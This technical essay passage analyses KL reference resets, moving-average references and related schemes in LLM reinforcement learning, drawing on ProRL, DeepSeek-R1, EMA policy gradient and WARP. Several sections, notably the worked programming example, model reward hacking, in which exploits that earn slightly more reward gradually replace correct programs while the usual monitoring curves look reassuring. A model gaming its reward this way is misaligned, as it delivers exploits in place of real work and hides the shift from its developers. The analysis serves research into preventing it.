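A reference reset replaces the reference model with a copy of the current policy. The KL penalty then has little effect for a while, so the policy can keep changing from that point. *Scaling Up RL* describes a training run in which NVIDIA relied on these resets. NVIDIA calls the approach prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL.

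The run started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and took about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on 32 H100 chips. At each step, the policy generated 16 responses per prompt within a context of about 8,000 tokens, and the algorithm made four gradient updates. The KL coefficient was 0.0001. The clip bounds were 0.2 and 0.4, so clipping removed the incentive for further change once a token's probability had fallen 20% below or risen 40% above its value under the rollout policy. NVIDIA took the wider upper bound, called clip-higher, from DAPO. It lets unlikely tokens gain more probability, which slows the loss of variety.

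### Eight runs and what ended them

NVIDIA trained in eight runs, each continuing from the last. Between some runs it did what it calls a hard reset, replacing the reference model and clearing the optimiser's state (the running averages of past gradients that set the size of each weight change).

| Run | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start, without instruction-following data | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
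| 2 | Hard reset only | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Responses suddenly grew longer, as the model repeated answers without stopping |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | Responses became a little shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt, two hard resets | Scores and response length both rose |
| 8 | 16,000-token context, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

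NVIDIA reset the reference model in response to two problems. When it simply extended run 1, validation scores on Codeforces programming problems fell sharply. At other times, gains levelled off and the KL divergence from the reference model jumped.

A plateau and a collapse seem to be opposite problems. A plateau could mean that the penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference, which a reset would relieve. After a collapse, the policy has already degraded, so loosening the penalty is an odd remedy. A reset could still work if training also returned to a checkpoint from before the collapse, but then much of the recovery would be due to the earlier checkpoint. NVIDIA describes the new reference only as a more recent snapshot of the policy.

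NVIDIA decided when to intervene by watching a validation set that included parts of its own evaluation benchmarks, such as AIME 2024, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). The final scores on those benchmarks are therefore probably slightly inflated. The stated length of the run also needs correcting. NVIDIA mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts ProRL at about 2,000 steps, which is around 8,000 gradient updates at four per step.

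### The gains, and what produced them

The final model beat its starting point in all five task families. NVIDIA's report gives different figures for three of them in its introduction and results section, and does not explain why. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Task family | Problems | Reward | Gain (introduction) | Gain (results section) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 0 or 1 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
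| Programming | 24,000 | Share of tests passed | 13.9 | not stated |
| Science | 25,000 | 0 or 1 | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Graded | 54.8 | not stated |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | Graded | 18.1 | 22.0 |

The discrepancies are too small to matter for the overall result. The logic puzzle figure is more misleading because it partly reflects formatting. The starting model consistently put its answers in a LaTeX box when the puzzles required answer tags, so it failed even simple arithmetic puzzles. Training quickly fixed this formatting error.

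The contribution of the resets is hard to isolate. Between most runs, NVIDIA also made other changes, such as new data, a new penalty or more responses per prompt, and it lists the chance to make such changes as an advantage of a hard reset. Run 2 is the clearest case because it differs from the collapsed extension of run 1 only in the hard reset, but that reset changed both the reference model and the optimiser state. A proper test would continue from one checkpoint in four ways: with neither reset, with each alone, and with both. NVIDIA ran only the first and last of these, once each.

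NVIDIA tested the KL penalty itself by comparing four settings early in training. With plain GRPO and $\beta=0$, the policy's entropy fell sharply and stayed low. The fall was slower with a KL coefficient of 0.0001, with clip-higher and no penalty, or with a bonus that switches on when entropy drops below a target. NVIDIA then combined the penalty with clip-higher, but none of the four settings did, so the comparison can't show whether the penalty still helps once clip-higher is in place.

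Other studies disagree on whether the KL penalty is needed. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient as small as 0.0001, toward a frozen reference model, was enough to prevent this. In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model as NVIDIA for 4,380 steps with clip-higher, no KL penalty and no resets. Entropy stayed between about 1.0 and 1.6 late in training, and they saw no plateau that called for intervention. Their model averaged 54.87% on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 53.08% for the second version of ProRL, with about half the token budget by their estimate. The comparison somewhat favors JustRL, which was trained on mathematics alone, while NVIDIA trained on five families of tasks. Still, the result shows that a long run from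 this starting model can work without the penalty, and therefore without resets.

### Resets by the clock

NVIDIA published the second version in August 2025, in a post titled *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*. This version made resets routine, replacing the reference model with a copy of the policy every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence spikes or validation scores stall. The optimiser keeps its state. NVIDIA describes the new reference as the current policy in one place and as the current best checkpoint in another, and the two differ after a collapse.

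Keeping the optimiser state suggests that clearing it was not essential to the method, but the change is hard to interpret because much else changed too. NVIDIA lowered the upper clip bound to 0.28, normalised advantages over the whole batch, and applied a length penalty intermittently, for example for 100 updates followed by 500 without it. It also replaced the K3 estimator of the KL divergence with K2 and limited each token's log ratio to between -10 and 10 nats.

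DeepSeek had used a stricter schedule. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, regardless of scores. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model with no prior fine-tuning, ran for 10,400 steps, or 26 stages, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The most visible jump came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens but did not reset the reference model. DeepSeek does not explain the reset schedule in its training description. R1-Zero is evidence that scheduled resets are compatible with a very long run, but not much evidence that they help.

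The same rule applied in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1 itself. The second stage lasted 1,700 steps. It added learned reward models for general requests only in the last 400 steps, because DeepSeek found that longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. A penalty toward the initial model is supposed to make such a limit less necessary.

DeepSeek and NVIDIA count steps differently. A DeepSeek step is one gradient update, while an NVIDIA step in the July report was four. If the second version of ProRL kept that ratio, its resets every 200 to 500 steps were 800 to 2,000 updates apart, and DeepSeek reset its reference model two to five times as often.

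*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes resetting the reference model, but for a different purpose. Its method rewards shorter reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Penalizing divergence from a regularly refreshed reference keeps each change small. When resets are frequent enough, the penalty mostly limits how fast the policy changes.

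### Completed stages divide the coefficient by their number

A reset loosens the penalty permanently, and in the ideal case it is possible to say by how much. Suppose that every stage runs until it reaches the optimum of its own penalised objective. Stage 1 then ends at the exponential tilt of the initial model $p_0$. Stage 2 takes that distribution as its reference and tilts it again, and so on:

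$$p_k(y)\propto p_{k-1}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting each stage into the next gives, after $K$ stages,

$$p_K(y)\propto p_0(y)\,e^{KR(y)/\beta}=p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/(\beta/K)}.$$

This is the optimum for a single run with the initial model as a frozen reference and coefficient $\beta/K$. If the coefficient differs between stages, the effective coefficient satisfies $1/\beta_{\text{eff}}=\sum_k 1/\beta_k$. Ackermann and colleagues derive the $\beta/K$ result in an appendix. Their controlled test of whether resets behave like a smaller coefficient is discussed with the schemes that lower the coefficient directly.

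In the running programming example, the initial model wrote a correct program 19% of the time, for a reward of 1, and an exploit 1% of the time, for a reward of 1.1. With $\beta=0.5$ in each stage, the policy changes as follows.

| Completed stages | Effective coefficient | Correct | Exploit | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.612 | 0.039 | 0.349 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.904 | 0.087 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
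| 10 | 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0.000 |
| 15 | 0.033 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.000 |
| 26 | 0.019 | 0.095 | 0.905 | 0.000 |

Each stage multiplies the odds of the exploit against a correct program by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. The odds start at 1 to 19, so they are even after $5\ln 19\approx14.7$ stages. After 26 stages, as many as R1-Zero had, exploits would outnumber correct programs by about 9.5 to 1. The limit on how much any response can gain grows much faster, from a factor of $e^{2}\approx7.4$ after one stage to $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ after five, so a penalty that looks strong at every moment is weak over the whole run.

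The usual monitoring would not reveal this. Average reward keeps rising, from 1.01 after five stages to 1.05 after fifteen, but practically all of the rise comes from exploits replacing correct programs. A developer who resets whenever improvement stalls would take it as a sign that the resets are working. The logged KL divergence also looks reassuring, because the fifth stage moves the policy only 0.003 nats from its reference and no later stage moves it more than about 0.005. After five stages the policy is 1.65 nats from the initial model, but a log of the distance from the current reference doesn't show this. Anyone who uses resets should keep a copy of the initial model and log the distance from that as well.

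*FABSVer* (2026), a method for training mathematical reasoning and self-checking, describes the reset as "releasing the KL budget". It uses an inequality in which the KL divergence, plus a constant set by the reference model, limits the average reward a policy can reach. Resetting the reference lifts that limit. But the same inequality also limits the reward's average error, which is why a small KL divergence was reassuring, and the reset lifts that limit too. A developer who mistook the fifth stage's 0.003 nats for the distance from the initial model would conclude from the inequality that the reward's average error was at most 0.02, when it is actually 0.14.

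Resets also preserve the effects of old rewards. Each stage adds its reward to the exponent, so if developers change the reward between stages, the policy is tilted by the sum. Suppose they remove the bonus for short programs after five stages, so that exploits and correct programs both earn 1. If the initial model were still the reference, the new optimum would return the odds of an exploit to 1 to 19. With resets, the odds stay at 1 to 7 however long training continues. If developers instead fix the tests so that exploits fail, each further stage cuts the odds by a factor of 7.4, and the problem soon disappears. NVIDIA made this second kind of correction in its fourth run, when it began penalising unfinished responses.

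The $\beta/K$ result assumes that training minimises the reverse KL divergence. With K3, which the July report used, the gradient resembles that of the forward KL divergence, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also shows. In the programming example, with each kind of program treated as a single token, repeating the forward-KL optimum gives 26% exploits after five stages, compared with 12.5% for the tilt, and the two kinds of program become equally common after about ten stages. K2 fits the result better because its gradient follows the reverse KL divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that K2's bias is generally smaller than K3's when the responses are slightly out of date. The second version of ProRL should therefore follow the $\beta/K$ rule more closely than the first. Neither will follow it exactly, because both penalise tokens separately, which shifts the odds a little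 further at each stage.

### Equal rewards keep their odds, but chance drift stays

Each stage multiplies the probabilities of responses with equal rewards by the same factor, so in the ideal case their odds relative to each other stay as they were in the original reference. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) derives this for repeated rounds in which each optimum becomes the next reference. If the exploit in the example earned exactly 1, resets would not raise its odds relative to other responses that earn 1.

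In real training, sampling noise shifts these odds, and the KL penalty against a frozen reference model pulls them back. After a reset, the new reference includes whatever drift has built up, so the penalty pulls the odds toward the drifted values instead.

When the reference model is reset, drift accumulates like a random walk. Suppose each stage leaves a random error of 0.5 nats in the log odds between two equally rewarded kinds of response. With a frozen reference model, the error would stay around that size. With resets over 26 stages, it typically grows to $0.5\sqrt{26}\approx2.5$ nats, a factor of about 13 in the odds. Exploits that begin as 5% of passing programs could end up at 40%, or at 0.4%. Either direction is equally likely at first, but under the growth condition of Moya and colleagues, training itself can increase the exploits' share further once they make up more than half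 of passing responses.

Resetting the reference model gives up only as much protection as the KL penalty was providing. By the rough estimate made earlier, a coefficient of 0.001 needs about 120 batches of 8,192 responses before its pull on a phrase that has drifted by one nat stands out from the noise. DeepSeek generated responses for R1-Zero in batches of that size and used only 25 of them between resets, so the penalty never had time to correct much. At NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.0001, the estimate was 12,000 batches, several times the length of the whole run. So in both runs the reset gave up very little protection. At 0.04, the pull exceeds the noise within a single batch, so the choice between a frozen and a reset reference would matter.

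### Does the KL term come to dominate?

NVIDIA resets the reference model because the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss as training goes on, until the policy hardly moves. In their survey, Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL divergence suppresses the useful gradient. This explanation, though natural, doesn't fit well with a KL coefficient of 0.0001.

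The value of the loss is the wrong thing to look at. GRPO subtracts the group average from the rewards, so the advantages in every group sum to zero. At the first update on a new batch, when all the probability ratios equal 1, the reward part of the objective is therefore exactly zero whether the policy solves 5% of the problems or 95%, and any nonzero KL term will dominate the loss.

The gradient determines how the weights change. Suppose a token has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model. On average, a K3 penalty pushes down the token's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability) with strength $\beta\times(0.6-0.5)$, or 0.00001. If choosing this token instead of the alternative raises the chance of a right answer by $\Delta$, and the rewards in the group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reward pushes the logit up with strength $0.6\times0.4\times\Delta/0.5=0.48\,\Delta$.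 The two are equal at $\Delta\approx0.00002$, so the penalty is stronger only for choices that change the success rate by less than about 0.002 percentage points. The penalty is useful for those choices because it counteracts noise.

The KL penalty also looks small when summed over a whole response. Responses in the JustRL run settled at 4,000 to 5,000 tokens. If the policy has moved by 0.05 nats per token on average, a 5,000-token response has a KL divergence of 250 nats. Multiplied by 0.0001, that gives a penalty of 0.025, against a reward of 1 for a right answer. At 0.5 nats per token, which would mean that the two models differ noticeably in almost every sentence, the penalty is 0.25. Both per-token figures are guesses, but even the higher one gives 2,500 nats, a quarter of the 10,000 that would cancel the reward.

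A small model of a single stage shows when a reset should matter at all. Let the log probability of each response rise at a rate equal to its reward minus the penalty, relative to the average. Measure the length of a stage, $t$, so that without a penalty the log odds between a right and a wrong answer would grow by $t$ nats. With the penalty and $K$ stages, they grow by

$$K\,\frac{1-e^{-\beta t}}{\beta}.$$

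If $\beta t$ is large, each stage runs to completion and the total is $K/\beta$, as derived above. If $\beta t$ is small, the total is close to $Kt$, the same as with no penalty, so resets make almost no difference. For example, going from one right answer in ten to nine in ten takes 4.4 nats, and in this model a penalty with $\beta=0.0001$ would reduce that by about 0.02%.

NVIDIA's run did stall, and the K3 estimator is still a plausible cause. If the reference model gives a sampled token a million times the policy's probability, that token gets a weight of about 100, while advantages are around 1. It also adds a million nats to the logged total, which raises the logged average by 0.05 nats per token even in a batch of 256 prompts with 16 responses of 5,000 tokens each. A sudden jump in the measured KL divergence may therefore come from a few tokens and be a poor measure of how far the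 policy has moved.

Such a spike can slow learning after it has passed. NVIDIA used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight change by the recent size of the gradient. With common settings, it averages that size over about 1,000 updates, or 250 of NVIDIA's steps, so one very large gradient could shrink the following changes for a long time unless gradient clipping caught it. A hard reset would fix both problems, since the new reference removes the extreme ratios and clearing the optimiser removes the spike from its average. This explanation is speculative, but it is consistent with NVIDIA's next version, which kept the optimiser's state and in which K2 and the cap on log ratios prevented any token from getting a weight above $10\beta$.

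The observation behind *FABSVer*'s resets is also ambiguous. Late in training, reward rose slowly and the KL divergence barely increased. *FABSVer* takes this as a sign that the fixed reference model was holding the policy back, but a policy that had run out of things to learn would produce the same two curves. Continuing from the same checkpoint with $\beta=0$ would distinguish these explanations with little compute.

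### The plateau after 3,000 steps

ProRL eventually stopped improving despite regular resets, which suggests that the penalty was not the main obstacle. In a later post, *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, NVIDIA writes that its team "hit a wall" after thousands of steps, when progress stagnated or even reversed.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from the 3,000-step checkpoint in two ways. One kept the ProRL recipe with 16 responses per prompt. The other used 512 responses per prompt, with fewer prompts per step and a higher learning rate to suit the larger batch. The table combines these results with the 2,000-step scores and the longest run from NVIDIA's post. Hours are measured from the 3,000-step checkpoint.

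| Training | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 2,000 steps | – | 60.14 | 51.43 | 59.06 |
| ProRL, 3,000 steps | – | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 225 more steps | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| ProRL, 535 more steps | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 responses, 134 more steps | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 responses, 419 more steps | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

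The reversal is slight, since after 535 more steps the ProRL model still scored above the 3,000-step checkpoint in all three areas and its programming score was still rising. Training with 512 responses per prompt gave better results in slightly less time. At equal compute, its average advantage across more than 10,000 problems was only a third of a percentage point, though statistically significant.

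Both continuations used the ProRL framework, which includes periodic resets, so the reference model is unlikely to explain the gap between them. By 3,000 steps, resetting every 200 to 500 steps would have produced between 6 and 15 stages, and any restraint from the penalty would have shrunk accordingly. Liu and colleagues blame the small number of responses sampled per prompt. With only 16, most of the possible correct answers go unsampled, and an update that favours the sampled ones can reduce the probability of the rest. Their analysis covers a single idealised update on single tokens, and they tested no number of responses between 16 and 512 on the language model. Still, sampling more responses brought gains that further training with resets did not.

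## A reference model that follows the policy as a moving average

A reference reset releases the KL penalty all at once, after it has built up over hundreds of steps. A reference model that follows the policy can release it gradually. EMA Policy Gradient (Zhang and Ba, February 2026) does this by using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights as the reference. The idea comes from deep Q-learning, where a network that learns to predict the value of actions takes its training targets from a slowly changing copy of itself.

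At each reference update, the weights of the reference model change by the rule

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights and $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\eta=1$ the reference is frozen, and at $\eta=0$ every update is a full reset. Zhang and Ba recommend $\eta=0.99$ with an update every 10 steps, so each update moves the reference 1% of the way to the policy. The initial weights still make up about 37% of the reference after 1,000 steps, but less than 1% after 5,000. The value of $\eta$ did best in their own comparison, while the interval of 10 follows earlier practice in deep Q-learning. The scheme needs no more memory than an ordinary KL penalty, because the new reference overwrites the old one.

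### The penalty limits speed instead of distance

The lag, $\delta=\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the difference between the policy's weights and the reference's. When the lag is small, the KL divergence in the penalty is about $\frac12\delta^{\top}F\delta$, where the Fisher matrix $F$ measures how strongly the policy's output distribution reacts to small changes in its weights. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $F$ gives this sensitivity along one direction in weight space.

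With learning rate $\alpha$ and reward gradient $g$, Zhang and Ba show that the lag follows

$$\delta_{t+1}=(\eta I-\alpha\beta F)\,\delta_t+\alpha g_t.$$

Each step therefore multiplies any disturbance in the lag by $\eta-\alpha\beta\lambda$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Training is stable if this factor stays above −1 even in the most sensitive direction, which requires $\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}<1+\eta$. The table gives an example for each regime at $\eta=0.99$.

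| $\alpha\beta\lambda_{\max}$ | Example | Factor per step | Effect on a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $\eta$ | 0.5 | 0.49 | Shrinks smoothly |
| Between $\eta$ and $1+\eta$ | 1.5 | −0.51 | Overshoots in alternate directions, by less each time |
| Above $1+\eta$ | 2.1 | −1.11 | Overshoots by 11% more each time, until training diverges |

The same analysis gives a limit of 2 for a frozen reference and 1.99 for a moving one, so letting the reference move barely reduces stability. Training also seems unlikely to reach the limit. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta=0.001$, as in most of the experiments, plain gradient steps would become unstable only if $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeded about two billion. This figure is only a rough guide, because Zhang and Ba used the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight.

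The size of the lag says more about what the penalty does. If the gradient and the Fisher matrix stay constant, the lag along each direction settles at

$$\delta_*=\frac{\alpha g}{(1-\eta)+\alpha\beta\lambda}.$$

Substituting this into the policy's update shows that the policy keeps moving, at a fraction $(1-\eta)/\big((1-\eta)+\alpha\beta\lambda\big)$ of its speed without a penalty. For a frozen reference, $1-\eta$ is zero, so the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward. With a moving reference, the penalty only slows the policy, most strongly in the directions where small weight changes alter the output most.

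These formulas assume a reference update at every step. Updating every tenth step with $\eta=0.99$ is close to updating every step with $\eta=0.999$. The penalty would then halve the policy's speed in directions where $\alpha\beta\lambda=0.001$ and cut it to a tenth where $\alpha\beta\lambda=0.009$.

The logged KL divergence now reflects how fast the policy is moving rather than how far it has moved since training began. A policy that drifted steadily in one direction for 10,000 steps would show a constant divergence. The logged value also depends on $\eta$. In directions where the penalty is weak, raising $\eta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the reference's lag ten times as long and the divergence a hundred times as large, although the policy moves no faster.

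### Results in mathematics and search

Zhang and Ba compared a moving reference with a frozen one, using GRPO with clip-higher. Both setups used $\beta = 0.001$ and trained all of the model's weights.

For mathematics, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that NVIDIA started from, on 40,000 problems with known answers, many of them from past competitions. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

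| Benchmark | Initial model | Frozen reference | Moving reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.3 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.9 | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Minerva | 25.6 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 27.7 | 29.8 |
| OlympiadBench (text only) | 44.6 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Average | 43.0 | 50.3 | 52.8 |

The gain is consistent across all six benchmarks, but the table has one score per method and no error bars. One lucky training run could improve the results on all six, so this is weaker evidence than six independent improvements. The cause of the gain is also not entirely clear. The experiments section attributes it to the moving reference, while the abstract attributes it to the whole method, which includes a new KL estimator.

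The moving reference also raised Pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts is correct. Reasoning training often improves single attempts but narrows the range of solutions the model produces, which lowers Pass@16. A frozen reference keeps pulling the policy back toward the initial model's variety, so it could preserve that range better than a moving one, but at $\beta=0.001$ this advantage apparently did not matter or something else outweighed it.

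For the second task, Zhang and Ba trained the base version of Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions using a search engine. Three of the seven test sets contain general questions, and four contain multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. Averaging the published scores within each group shows where the moving reference and the denser 32-token estimator each helped.

| Training | General | Multi-hop | All seven |
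|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Frozen reference | 47.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |
| Moving reference | 51.2 | 22.5 | 34.8 |
| Moving reference, denser reverse KL | 52.5 | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Moving reference, denser forward KL | 52.8 | 34.5 | 42.3 |

The denser forward KL scored 11.1 points higher than the frozen reference. The moving reference accounted for 3.6 of those points and the estimator for 7.5. The moving reference helped about equally on general and multi-hop questions. The estimator helped only in its forward version, adding 1.6 points on general questions and 12 on multi-hop ones. That run also used half the learning rate of the others, but the lower rate probably doesn't explain the gain, because the reverse version reached 42.5 at the full rate once it had an extra term to keep probability spread over more tokens.

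The search figures have changed between versions. In the abstract on the site of the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang and Ba report an average relative gain of 33.3% over GRPO and a score of 44.1 on HotpotQA, a multi-hop set. In the current text, these figures are 35.6% and 45.8. A change of estimator may explain the difference, because a 33.3% gain implies an average of about 41.6, which they now report for a noisier variant of the estimator. The mathematics result, 53.9 on OlympiadBench, is the same in both abstracts.

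Zhang and Ba needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse, but JustRL remained stable without a penalty. Where a penalty is needed, a moving reference seems to be enough, so preventing collapse in these runs does not require keeping the policy close to the initial model throughout training.

### An idealised limit: 100 small updates equal one reset

The moving reference loosens the penalty over time. An idealised calculation shows how fast, assuming that averaging two models' weights acts like averaging their log-probabilities and that the policy reaches its optimum for the current reference before each reference update.

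Suppose that after $n$ updates the reference is the initial model tilted by a factor $e^{a_nR}$, where $R$ is the reward. The optimal policy adds another $1/\beta$ to the exponent, so it is tilted by $e^{(a_n+1/\beta)R}$. The next update averages the two exponents:

$$a_{n+1}=\eta\,a_n+(1-\eta)\Big(a_n+\frac1\beta\Big)=a_n+\frac{1-\eta}{\beta}.$$

Since $a_0=0$, the policy's exponent after $n$ updates is $\big(1+(1-\eta)n\big)/\beta$, which gives an effective coefficient of

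$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\beta}{1+(1-\eta)n}.$$

With $\eta=0$ this is the $\beta/K$ rule for resets, since $n$ resets divide the run into $K=n+1$ stages. With $\eta=0.99$, 100 updates halve the coefficient, as one reset does. In the programming example with $\beta=0.5$ and an update every 10 steps, the policy would change as follows.

| Steps | Reference updates | Effective coefficient | Correct | Exploit | Wrong |
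|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.612 | 0.039 | 0.349 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.865 | 0.068 | 0.067 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| 9,000 | 900 | 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0.000 |
| 14,000 | 1,400 | 0.033 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.000 |

With a moving average, as with resets, the exploit eventually takes over. This happens more slowly with the recommended setting than with DeepSeek's schedule for R1-Zero. Over 10,400 steps, resets every 400 steps divide the coefficient by 26 in the ideal case, and the moving average divides it by about 11.

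### Where the approximation may fail

Averaging weights would average the logits exactly if a model's logits were a linear function of its weights. A neural network is roughly linear for small changes in its weights, so the assumption is reasonable when the reference stays close to the policy but doubtful when a large $\eta$ or a high learning rate moves the two far apart. Even with exactly averaged logits, the model has to rescale its probabilities at every token, which adds some probability to responses along which the policy and reference differ most, much as a token-level penalty does.

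*WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect support. When it moved the weights of trained models part of the way back to their starting point, the KL divergence fell proportionally more than the reward did. Averaging log-probabilities would have the same effect, since for small changes, going halfway back halves the gain in reward but leaves only a quarter of the divergence. Other kinds of averaging could also produce this pattern, so the result is consistent with the assumption but doesn't confirm it.

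The assumption that the policy reaches its optimum is much less realistic, because at $\beta=0.001$ the policy is still far from it after the 10 steps between reference updates. The calculation also requires a reverse KL penalty, but the plain moving-reference run in the search task used K3, whose gradient follows the forward KL, and one of the denser estimators penalised the forward KL directly.

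The loosening hardly matters if training stops far short of the optimum. In the small model of a training stage used earlier for resets, suppose that training without a penalty would raise the log odds of a right answer on a problem by 5 nats, which takes the success rate from about 8% to 92%. A penalty toward a frozen reference with $\beta=0.001$ reduces that rise by about 0.0125 nats, which changes the success rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. A moving reference could recover no more than this, yet the reported gains are 2.5 points in mathematics and 3.6 in search.

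So the gains probably have another source. One possibility is that a moving reference reduces the extreme weight K3 puts on tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing. As the reference follows the policy, its probability for those tokens falls too, and the weights shrink. This cannot fully explain the gains, because Zhang and Ba found that $\eta=0.99$ also beat a frozen reference when both used the denser estimator. With an exact forward KL, the pull on a token's logit is $\beta$ times the difference between two probabilities, so it can never exceed $\beta$.

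Ramé and colleagues suggest a different benefit. Averaging a model's weights over many steps often gives better predictions than the latest weights alone, because some of the noise from individual updates cancels out. A penalty toward that average therefore acts as mild distillation from a better model. This would help explain why the denser estimator adds so much, since it passes on the reference's probabilities for many tokens at once. Repeated runs with a frozen reference and a smaller coefficient, such as 0.0005, would show whether the reference's movement itself matters.

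### Forerunners in preference training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applied moving references to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed collection of better and worse responses, without sampling or a separate reward model. Its version, TR-DPO, either mixes the policy into the reference at every step or replaces the reference with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, mixing worked best when the policy's share was between 0.5 and 0.6, which keeps the reference no more than two steps behind. Copying every 512 steps gave significant improvements on both test tasks. On a general benchmark with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, moving the reference raised DPO's win rate by 9.5 points, as judged by GPT-4.

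It is odd that such different delays both work well. The explanation may be that the DPO loss flattens as the policy's preference for the better response grows relative to the reference's. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that training can then get stuck lowering the probability of good and bad responses alike, and that updating the reference restores the curvature needed to escape. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, instead presents TR-DPO as a fix for a KL penalty that grows until it dominates the loss. That account fits DPO poorly, because a growing log ratio in favour of the better response lowers the DPO loss. Under either explanation, the results are weak evidence about GRPO, because its loss has a different shape.

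*WARP* is closer to reasoning training because its policy learns from its own responses. Ramé and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 7B for conversation against a learned reward model, with a moving reference, $\beta=0.1$ and up to 9,000 steps. They compared this with frozen references at $\beta=0$, 0.01 and 0.1. With no penalty, the reward rose quickly but largely through hacking, and they stopped the run after about 1,000 steps, when it reached 200 nats from the initial model. The reward levelled off at about −0.62 with $\beta=0.1$ and about −0.46 with $\beta=0.01$. The run with the moving reference reached a higher reward than both, although the run with $\beta=0.01$ matched it at small distances from the initial model.

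Ramé and colleagues call this effect automatic annealing, meaning that the constraint relaxes by itself during training. This is consistent with the idealised formula, in which the effective coefficient falls from 0.1 to 0.01 after 900 steps and to about 0.001 after 9,000, given $\eta=0.99$ and an update at every step. The general set-up gives $\eta=0.99$, but the description of this comparison gives 0.9, which would bring the coefficient down to 0.01 after only 90 steps. A moving reference should therefore overtake a frozen one with a coefficient of 0.01, but the comparison lacks a frozen reference at 0.001. Here $\beta$ is large enough for the loosening to matter, unlike in the reasoning runs.

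Higher reward also did not clearly lead to better behaviour. Ramé and colleagues warn that their reward model is accurate only near the initial model. In pairwise comparisons with three Mistral models, the policy trained with only the moving reference scored 0.37, 0.16 and 0.07, about the same as Google's Gemma 1.1 release. The full method reached 0.45, 0.26 and 0.18 after three rounds. Each round merged two separately trained policies and moved the result back toward that round's starting point, keeping 30% of the change in weights.

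Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Zhang and Ba list as related work, was already based on moving the policy back. It keeps a moving average of the policy but does not use it as the reference. Periodically, it replaces the policy with the average and then resets the average to the initial model, so the initial weights always have a share in the next restart. If that share is one half, the policy never restarts further from the initial model, measured in weights, than it can travel in one cycle. This limit holds for any number of cycles, whereas a reference that only moves forward sets no such limit.

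## Lowering the KL coefficient over time, tested against resets

Resets and moving averages loosen the KL penalty by changing the reference model. Developers can also keep the initial model as the reference and lower the coefficient $\beta$ during training. This is simpler, and the logged KL divergence is measured from the same model for the whole run. If resets help only because they weaken the penalty, a falling coefficient should help just as much. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarisation, not reasoning.

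### Feedback control, decay and removal

The oldest of these schedules doesn't fix the values of $\beta$ in advance. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the initial model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

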